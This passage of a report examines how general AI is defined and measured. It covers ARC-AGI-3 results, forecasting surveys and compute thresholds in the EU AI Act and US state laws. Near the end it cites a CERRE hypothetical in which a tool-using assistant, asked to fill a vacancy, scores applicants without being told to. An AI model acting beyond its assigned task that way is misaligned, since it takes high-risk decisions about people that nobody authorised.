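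Other developers have reported that harnesses help Claude Opus 5 as well. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Opus 5 in a general-purpose harness, and TNW reports that the model cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia. Outside developers can't normally access the hidden games, so these results presumably come from the public ones. Anyone can study those beforehand, which makes the results much weaker evidence than ARC Prize's own tests.

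One prize-winning entrant in the competition for open-source systems found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones. ARC Prize reports that the entry's best run had all of its extra components turned off.

A model can also build the tools itself. ARC Prize tried Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs first to find its way, then to handle combat, and then to predict where the patrols would move. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness in which a model saves reusable skills and revises its own prompt as it plays. People built both harnesses, but once a game starts, the model makes the changes that game requires. Under a definition based on who does the adapting, those changes count towards calling the model general.

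### How new the games still are

The hidden games remain secret, but developers have known their format since the preview in July 2025. They could have used AI to generate thousands of similar games and trained their models on those. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls this domain-specific overfitting and promises to discount it as far as possible. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has done it.

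ARC Prize monitors the gap between scores on public and hidden games because a change in it can reveal that a model has been exposed to one set. But training on similar games could raise both scores and leave the gap unchanged. The gap is also hard to interpret because ARC Prize has described the games' relative difficulty inconsistently. Its April paper says the public games are easier, while the testing policy in force in November says they are harder than the semi-private ones.

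The March scores, which were close to zero, are therefore the best evidence of how models perform on a format that was still fairly new. The later scores are much higher, but by then the models' developers knew the test better. Astra's low action counts make pure memorisation unlikely, because the rules differ from game to game and it had to discover them. But the counts don't show how much it had practised on similar games beforehand.

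### Beyond the games

ARC Prize says that its games are closed and deterministic, so they don't represent the complexity of the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the designers have made sure that each game can be won. A manager who takes over a failing shop may find that customers react differently to the same offer on different days, and that the shop can't be saved.

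The games also leave out nearly everything that involves other people. They use no language, so a player never has to ask a question, notice that an instruction is ambiguous or decide whether to believe someone. A player who makes a mistake only has to take extra actions. This makes the games a poor model of surgery, where one serious mistake may kill the patient, and a surgeon who needs fewer attempts than average may still make one.

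Learning in ARC-AGI-3 is short-lived as well. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and a model's notes are limited to one game. A system could therefore score 100% without being able to retain a skill for a week, an ability for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points. The games also can't test what Wang calls working in real time, because nothing happens until the player moves.

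It is also unknown how well ARC-AGI-3 predicts learning outside games. The benchmark came out too late to be included in Krakauer's common-factor study. One comparison is discouraging. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on an index of varied tasks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, and did worse than that model on banking support and scientific programming. (The firm has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks.) But the index mostly measures skill at fairly familiar work, so a model could have become a much better learner without scoring higher on it. A direct check would be to give several models an unfamiliar job, such as learning the procedures of a real office over some weeks, and see whether those with the best ARC-AGI-3 scores needed the least help.

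## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

Forecasts of general AI range from 2027 to the end of the century. Some of that range reflects uncertainty about how fast AI will improve. But forecasters also use the same words for very different events, such as passing four named tests, beating professionals at every office job, or making every human occupation automatable. Two people who agree about everything that will happen could therefore give dates decades apart.

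### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines its members' probability estimates for a future event into one forecast. Its long-running questions about "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system" each require a single system to meet four criteria. The criteria below come from Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) and from *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the second, harder question on the play-money betting site Manifold.

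| Question | Criterion | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Performance |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on Winograd schemas | Performance |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | Performance |
| Weakly general | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Learning |
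| First general | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine | Performance |
| First general | Assemble a large model car from written instructions, using a robot body | Performance |
| First general | Average 90% on a set of questions covering many academic subjects | Performance |
| First general | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems with a single answer each | Performance |

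In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. In a Winograd schema, the machine must work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy.

Only the Atari criterion tests learning directly, by limiting the system to 100 hours of play. That is plenty for a person but very little for many AI systems. OpenAI Five had about four million times as much practice at Dota 2, though that is a much harder game. The limit applies only to play, so a model pretrained on every online guide to Montezuma's Revenge could still qualify.

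The SAT criterion in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* once limited preparation too. It allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, though developers could freely use other mathematics problems. This was a rough way to stop developers from buying skill with training data, as Chollet would put it. Metaculus has since dropped the limit, so the criterion now tests only performance.

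The harder question has no such limits. A developer could train a robot on the same car kit for a year and still meet the criterion. The two-hour conversation might test some learning, since a judge could teach the system an invented card game and then play it, but the judge does not have to, and the system could forget the game the next day. On a learning definition, then, the "weakly general" question is in one respect stricter. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a similar worry, that a rigid model unable to create new capabilities for itself might still count. Its traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, but very few people have traded on it.

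The two medians have moved differently. In 2023, The Decoder reported that forecasters expected weakly general AI in 2026, about 25 years sooner than they had expected in early 2020. The median then moved later, to April 19, 2027 in an August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and to September 3, 2027 in late October 2026, even though AI models improved greatly in the fourteen months between. Over a shorter period, the median for the first general AI system moved more than two years earlier, from April 2033 in the February 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* to November 8, 2030 in October 2026.

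The forecast for the easier milestone has moved later while the forecast for the harder one has moved earlier, most likely because the easier one now depends on a detail. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, in which he counted three of the four criteria as met and only the 1984 Atari game as outstanding. He credited the three to three different models, and the question requires one system to do everything, but a more recent model could presumably manage all three. If he is right, the forecast is now largely about when somebody will get a general-purpose model to learn the game and publish the result.

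There is some evidence that forecasters did not expect the game itself to take long. In May 2025, the median forecast among 61 of them was January 29, 2026 on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which asks when AI will learn the game in under 30 minutes. That group was small, and its members may not be the same people who forecast weakly general AI.

The October forecast also puts a quarter of the probability before September 23, 2026, a date that had already passed. Some members may not have updated their numbers. But a forecaster can also reasonably believe that weakly general AI already exists and that nobody has checked, because the rules date the event to when someone publicly describes a qualifying system, even if judges only recognise it later.

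### Every task and every occupation

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. The project's *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the questions have stayed nearly the same, so changes in the answers don't come from new wording.

One question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another is about full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concern what machines could feasibly do, whether or not employers have adopted them.

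| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The occupation dates for 2022 and 2023 are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The newest figures are from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, which AI Impacts announced as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

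The gap is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the survey puts it 56 years later. According to Portfolio, the survey team says the reason is unclear, and that differences in definition and question framing may be part of it.

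For example, only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents also consider several specific jobs before the question about all occupations. Someone who has just thought about surgeons may find it harder to imagine full automation than someone who has thought only about "tasks" in the abstract.

Respondents may also think of an occupation as more than a list of tasks. A shop manager, for example, has to notice when a supplier becomes unreliable and decide what to do, and nobody would write that down as a task beforehand. If so, the question about occupations may lead people to think about adaptation, and the later date would partly reflect doubts that AI can adapt. This is a guess, because the survey has no question about what respondents had in mind.

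Neither question requires a general AI in Metaculus's sense. The definition uses the plural "machines", so a million narrow programs, one for each task, would satisfy it. Drexler's collection of AI services could reach high-level machine intelligence without any single general system inside it.

AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so respondents had not seen any of the models released since then. It invited people at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% replied. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey samples from.

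### A stricter standard, and milestones without the word "general"

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and members of the public. Its survey of April and May 2026 counted a system as AGI only if it outperformed a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

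The 2050 estimate assumes that AGI arrives this century. An 80% chance of AGI this century, with half of that chance falling by 2050, means only about a 40% chance by 2050, so the date by which the median expert thinks AGI is more likely than not to arrive is later than 2050. The 40% figure is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The word "every" also makes the forecast date later. A system that beat the top tenth of lawyers, accountants and programmers but lost to good psychotherapists would not yet qualify. The Metaculus criteria, by contrast, do not depend on the hardest occupation.

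The panel also estimated when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, which is much easier to measure. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. So the experts expect a gap of about 20 years between day-long software tasks and AGI as the panel defines it.

Some forecasters avoid the word "general". The AI Futures Project, which models AI timelines, uses a milestone called the "automated coder", a system that could replace an AI company's entire programming staff, even if it were very bad at law or nursing. The group tracks this milestone because programming is a large part of building better AI, so automating it could make all the later milestones arrive sooner.

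In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system that "could autonomously build its own successor" would exist by the end of 2028, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports tentative extrapolations suggesting that by mid-2028 AI will automate AI research projects that last months. But it also says that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

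Clark's forecast is partly about who does the work, because "autonomously" excludes a system that speeds up a human team without replacing it. The definition of an automated coder has the same requirement, but only for coding. Both forecasts are more specific than most forecasts of AGI, so it should be easier to tell whether they have come true.

### What to measure

A forecaster who defines general AI by capability can track benchmark scores and, above all, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It found that the length at which AI systems succeed half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. The forecaster can extend that trend to predict when AI will reach tasks that take a person a day, a month or a year.

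The date depends heavily on how reliable the system has to be. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that METR's data fit a simple model in which a system is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. If H is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, the length at which it succeeds with probability p is:

length(p) = H × log(1/p) / log 2

A system with an H of 16 hours has a limit of about 5 hours at 80% reliability and about 14 minutes at 99%. (*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* says that the 80% figure is about a quarter of H, but this formula makes it about a third.) An employer who needs work to be right 99 times in 100 would have to wait about six more doublings of H, or about three and a half years at seven months each, for a system that could handle a 16-hour task.

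Benchmark scores have other faults. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites signs that models had memorised parts of SWE-bench, a popular test of fixing software bugs. It also cites a finding that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the academic question set in the Metaculus criteria, have errors in their official answers. A system that always gave the right answer might therefore score only about 93.5%, not far above the 90% that the criteria require.

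A forecaster who defines general AI by who does the adapting would measure the human work that each new task requires. Suppose an insurer uses the same AI model in three departments. Engineers spend 200 hours preparing it for the first, 190 for the second and 185 for the third. By this definition the model is still narrow, even if its benchmark scores doubled over that period. If the third department had needed only two hours, the forecaster should treat that as a sign of progress toward general AI, even with no change in benchmark scores.

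Few organisations publish figures like these. Anthropic's index of how much of its research is led by AI comes close, but it covers one company and one kind of work. Forecasters mostly extrapolate task lengths because those are the numbers they have. This may make their forecasts look more certain than they would if they included the cost of putting AI to work in a new place.

### Whether AI must keep learning

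In a 2025 interview, Andrej Karpathy put AGI about a decade away. One of his main reasons was that models lack continual learning, so a user can't tell a model something and rely on it to remember. He said that people build up experience during the day and seem to absorb some of it into the brain during sleep, while a model starts each session from the same weights. He also named other weaknesses, including poor use of computers, and thought it would take about ten years to work through them all.

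Karpathy defines AGI by capability, as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, but he thinks a system needs to keep learning in order to do those tasks. A new employee is of limited use in the first week and becomes valuable by learning how the firm works. A model that can't learn in this way can't do the whole job.

Scott Alexander argues for an earlier date in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks AI is in a sense already smart enough, since it can answer questions in quantum physics that are harder than most office work, but is held back because it gets confused, hallucinates and is poor at acting on its own or understanding its situation. Judging by task lengths, he thinks these weaknesses are shrinking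 fast enough for AI to reach human level around the early end of his range.

On this view, AI may not need to learn the way people do. A model that can work for weeks, keep good notes and read the firm's files might do the job without any change to its weights. But Alexander lists a shortage of continuous learning or memory that "hackish scratchpads can't compensate for" among the reasons AGI might come later than he expects.

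The main question is how much of what people learn at work can go into notes, since some practical knowledge is hard to write down. Karpathy gave his estimate before the 2026 models came out. Those models' results on ARC-AGI-3 show that general memory features can help a great deal within a game lasting minutes. This weakens his argument as it applies to short jobs, but it is little evidence about a job lasting a year.

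Alexander's definition also leaves out some of the work of adaptation. He expects a delay, which he calls the diffusion gap, between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives a 50% chance that it will last less than ten years. The gap includes the time needed to "onboard/train it for specific use cases". A system that needed a year of preparation by engineers at every firm could therefore meet Alexander's definition of AGI, while Goertzel would call it narrow.

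### Disagreements that a shared definition would not settle

Asking different people about the same event can help separate disagreements about definitions from disagreements about future capabilities. In a survey by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. People may differ a little over what counts as Nobel-level, but that can hardly explain a gap of 52 percentage points, so the two groups disagree about what AI will be able to do.

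In the same survey, more than half of the Anthropic staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they now do at work, compared with only 5% of US workers. This result is less clear because each respondent was forecasting a different event, even though the wording was the same. A programmer and a roofer could both be right about their own jobs. The groups also have different experience with AI. Among people who use it at work, 59% of the staff said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults.

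Researchers given the same definition of AGI still disagree about when it will arrive. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years and 19.4% expected one in three to five years. Yet 52.4% said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and some of the spread may still come from the definition, since "a wide range" and "well-trained" are open to interpretation.

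The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows a disagreement about facts more clearly, because everyone forecast the same measurement. When the survey began, the longest software task that AI could complete at 80% reliability took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which is a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight-hour tasks in the autumn of 2027, but the same group's median forecast was 2030. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they answered the two questions without comparing them. Someone who expects the trend to continue disagrees with them about how fast AI will progress, and agreeing on a definition of AGI would not resolve that disagreement.

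Other forecasts would change if everyone adopted one definition. The table shows whether each date should move earlier or later under the institute's definition, which we use because it is demanding and fairly specific.

| Forecast | Current median | Likely change under the institute's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 2027 | Much later, since the four tests are far easier than a profession |
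| Metaculus, first general AI | 2030 | Later, although the system would no longer need a robot body |
| Alexander, 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | Later, since it would have to beat the best tenth in every such job |
| AI Impacts, every task | 2042 | Probably earlier, since physical tasks would not count |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | 2098 | Earlier, for the same reason |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | None |

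These changes would bring the dates closer together, but nobody knows by how much. The effect on the AI Impacts dates is the hardest to predict, because researchers gave answers 56 years apart to questions that ought to describe nearly the same event, and another wording might produce yet another date. Clark's forecast and the forecasts of task length would not change, since they don't depend on what "general" means.

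A definition based on who does the adapting could make the forecast dates earlier or later. If Karpathy is right, models will still need people to prepare them for each job long after they pass the Metaculus tests, and general AI will come later than those medians. If models learn to prepare themselves while they are still worse than the best professionals, general AI could come well before 2050. Forecasters could start by predicting how many hours of human work it will take to put a leading model to use in an office it has never encountered.

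## How laws and contracts draw the line

A company has to know whether a law covers its model before selling it, so legislators have looked for a line that companies can check for themselves. Most have started by defining general AI by capability, then used the amount of computation used in training as a proxy for what the model can do. Some rules depend on who adapts a system, but these mostly determine who is responsible for it, not whether it is general.

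### Breadth in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines a "general-purpose AI model" in Article 3 as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The model must also be one that other companies can build into a variety of products. A model that its developer uses only for research or prototyping doesn't count until it reaches the market.

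The EU AI Act's definition is based on capability and, unlike Stanford's definition of a foundation model, doesn't mention adaptation. A model that engineers have to fine-tune for every customer can meet it, and so can one that works out each customer's needs unaided. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages printed before the Act's articles, calls for a definition based on "key functional characteristics", which means what the model does.

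However, the Act doesn't set a level of performance. It gives no percentile for "competently" and no number of tasks for "a wide range", whereas Morris and colleagues put their "Competent" level at the median skilled adult. A company with a middling model could argue that it meets the Act's definition or that it doesn't.

The provider of a general-purpose model is the company that develops it, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. According to the *General FAQ* of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the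 market when the duties began.

### Computation as a stand-in for breadth

In July 2025 the European Commission published a simpler test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The Commission explains that nobody could feasibly write a precise list of the tasks a model must perform, and that the many companies affected needed a condition they could check easily.

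The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, such as adding two numbers, and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

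The number comes from another explanatory passage in the Act, which treats models with at least a billion parameters as general if they trained on a large amount of data. For many language models, a simple formula gives the computation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with a billion parameters reaches the threshold of 10^23 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Commission checked the threshold against eight widely used models of roughly this size, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. One model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, while another with 600 million parameters exceeds it because it was trained on 36 trillion.

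Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that an earlier draft set the threshold ten times lower, at 10^22 operations. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of the smaller models in its sample were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The threshold therefore partly reflects whom the Commission wanted to regulate, not only how much computation makes a model general. The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that when the guidelines came out, Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that might be.

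The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech would pass the test if its training took 10^24 operations, since it generates text, but the Commission would not call it general-purpose because it does only one thing well. The same applies to a model that writes music with lyrics. A chess model trained with 10^24 operations doesn't pass the test, because it produces neither language nor pictures, and it is also too narrow to be general-purpose. Conversely, a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. Training computation therefore creates only a presumption that a model is general-purpose, and the range of tasks it can do decides disputed cases. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

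The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". One imperfection is that it covers only training, so it can't reflect the harness, which made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

### The most advanced models

The Act places further duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

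The capability standard is relative. The Commission expects the required level to rise as models improve, so a 2028 model with the abilities of a leading 2025 model might not qualify on capability alone. The numerical threshold stays fixed unless the Commission uses its power to change it. Both tests rank models that the Act already counts as general, so neither separates narrow AI from general AI.

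Computation is a useful measure here because companies can estimate it early. A provider must estimate the total before the main training run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will exceed 10^25 operations. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark results. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that safeguards have made a highly capable model harmless.

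When counting operations, a company that generates 100 private training examples with a model and keeps the best ten must include the computation behind all 100. It may leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of any larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate. The last exclusion is a gap because such imitation, called distillation, can pass much of a large model's ability to a small one. Estimates may also be off by up to 30%, so a company that reports 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the line, might have used anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 11.7 × 10^24.

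### Who becomes the provider of a modified model

Companies often modify models that others have trained. The Act leaves open when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission proposed that this happens when the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The practical test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

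A company that fine-tunes a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations becomes a provider if the fine-tuning takes more than 2 × 10^24. The guidelines also count the computation used to produce any weights that a model starts from, so fine-tuning with more than 4 × 10^24 operations would bring the total above 10^25. The new provider would then presumably take on the systemic-risk duties too.

If the company doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, it must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold as the cutoff. That threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations if the original carries systemic risk and 10^23 if it doesn't.

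| Original model | Line if the original's computation is known | Line if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^24 operations, no systemic risk | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 6 × 10^25 operations, systemic risk | 2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

For the first model, the threshold is 60 times lower if the modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original. Two firms could each fine-tune it with 10^23 operations, and only the one that didn't know the figure would become a provider. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask for the figure and to choose models whose developers publish it.

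The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main pretraining run, and treats everything the original provider does to it afterwards as work on the same model, however large the change. If the company that trained the first model spends another 3 × 10^24 operations on it, the result is an updated model, whereas a customer who does the same has a new model and new duties. The rule therefore depends on who adapts the model, although the Act's definition of a general-purpose model does not.

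The practical test counts only adaptation that uses training computation. Writing a prompt or a tool therefore doesn't count, even when it changes the results completely, as Duke University's harness did for Claude Opus 4.6 on one game. If an engineer spent a year building tools around Claude for a wholesaler's accounts, the wholesaler would not become a provider of the model under this test, though other parts of the Act might apply to the finished product. It can also be unclear who modified a model. Many customers fine-tune a model through the developer's servers without receiving the weights, and the Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor in such cases.

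The new provider has lighter duties than the original one. It has to document only its own changes and the data it used. If the original model carried systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission thinks few modifications reach a third of the original computation today and wrote the rule mainly for future ones.

### Learning after release

The Act's definition of an "AI system", the broader term that covers finished products as well as the models inside them, includes the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) define adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change while it is in use. The Commission stresses that, because of the word "may", a system that never learns after release is still an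 AI system if it meets the other conditions.

The Commission excludes certain simple programs, such as some that only speed up established mathematical methods, because they have limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously.

The Commission adds that an adapted system may give different results than before for the same inputs. The Claude model that saved a note about a supplier's tax-inclusive prices seems to fit that description, if the harness that stores the note counts as part of the system.

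Adaptation has legal effects for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and many medical devices. A provider has to show in a conformity assessment that such a system meets the Act's requirements, and the system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

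According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes that a system makes by learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed at the start. Without this exception, a system that learned continuously would need continuous reassessment. The binding rule, which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, also requires the provider to have described the changes in the technical documentation.

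The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For example, a plan for software that detects tumours in scans might allow retraining on images from newer scanners, but not an extension to a different disease.

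Both arrangements allow for learning that people have anticipated. Chollet's stricter standard for generality concerns situations that neither the system nor its developers had met, which a developer can hardly list in a plan. The learning that would most increase a system's generality by his standard is therefore the most likely to need a new assessment. A provider might avoid this by setting limits on the results instead of listing the changes, for instance by requiring an error rate below 2% in every age group. The assessor would then have to decide how much unplanned learning to accept within those limits.

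A 2026 amendment postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027 for systems classed by their use and to August 2, 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

### Changes of purpose

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, examines cases where it is hard to tell who is responsible for a change to an AI system. Companies including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input to the project, which may matter because some of the paper's conclusions would limit what companies have to do.

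In one case, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to choose employees for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds a feature that judges candidates from videos. CERRE thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification, because the purpose, data and functions have all changed. It is less clear whether smaller changes would count, such as retraining the system every year on recent applications or using the vendor's settings page to change how it weighs each qualification. Changing the settings involves no new code or training data, but it could alter who gets an interview.

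The retailer can change a good deal without a new assessment if the vendor's original one covered a broad range of uses and settings. If it covered only entry-level jobs, the retailer has to do more of the later work. CERRE points out that vendors can therefore choose strategically how widely to define the assessment.

A general-purpose assistant has no such starting point, because nobody has assessed it for a particular high-risk use. Suppose a company turns one into a recruitment tool by writing a prompt that tells it to rank CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 of the Act, because it has given the assistant a high-risk purpose. The one-third rule for models does not apply, because the company has not trained anything.

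Suppose the same company gives all its staff the assistant for general office work, and someone in HR asks it to compare five candidates' experience. CERRE considers it unclear whether that is enough to make the company a provider. If it is, many ordinary employers would become providers of high-risk AI without meaning to. The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 puts more of the responsibility on the assistant's developer. According to Mayer Brown's summary, the guidance treats developers as intending high-risk uses if they present a system as broadly applicable and don't exclude those uses. Developers will presumably respond by excluding them in their terms, which moves responsibility back to employers whose staff ignore the terms.

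In CERRE's hardest case, an assistant that can plan and use tools starts doing work that counts as high-risk, although nobody deployed it for that. For instance, a manager might ask it to fill a vacancy quickly, and it might score the applicants without being told to. CERRE says that Article 25 is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The rule depends on identifying the person who changed the purpose, and in this case no person did.

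Changing one system can also make others that rely on it perform worse. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's surgical risk and passes the score to two others, which advise on anaesthetic doses and watch for complications after surgery. The first vendor recalibrates its program on newer patients, as its approved plan allows, and the program becomes more accurate for the elderly. The other two programs were tested with the old scores, so they may now perform worse even though their vendors haven't changed them. No single change was a substantial modification.

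### California and New York

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers only the largest models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started to train such a model. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

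Besides meeting the test for number of operations, the model must be a foundation model, which the statute defines as a model trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This definition closely resembles the Stanford one, and neither specifies who does the adapting.

California classifies a model by the total number of operations used to train it, including later fine-tuning. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.8 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 4 × 10^24. The total is 1.02 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model, even though the fine-tuning used only about 4% as much computation as the original training. In the EU, the Commission compares those two amounts to decide who is responsible for the model, and a different company that did the same fine-tuning would be far below the one-third line.

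The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it required the computation to have cost more than $100 million and did not require the model to be general. An enormous weather model could therefore have qualified. The bill also covered models made by distilling a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million, which would have closed part of the gap that the Commission's guidelines leave open. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought its terms much closer to California's.

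Both states would have to revisit their thresholds as training becomes more efficient. An early version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's author dropped this provision, along with coverage of foundation models below the compute threshold, to meet opponents' concerns. The state's technology department now recommends changes each year, but only the legislature can make them. This makes the line more predictable for companies, but slower to move if a much smaller model turns out to be just as capable.

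### Proposals to allow narrow AI and stop general AI

The laws described so far let companies build general AI but impose duties on those that do. Some campaigners want governments to ban general AI while still allowing narrow AI. They need a much firmer line between the two, because misclassifying a system would either ban a useful product or permit one they fear.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, made one such proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the danger comes from systems that are strong in all three. A program that predicts protein shapes may be highly intelligent in its field without being general or autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous and skilled but does only one job. Aguirre would let people build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three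 properties, with stricter rules as a system gains more of them. He would also limit the computation developers can use to train and run a model.

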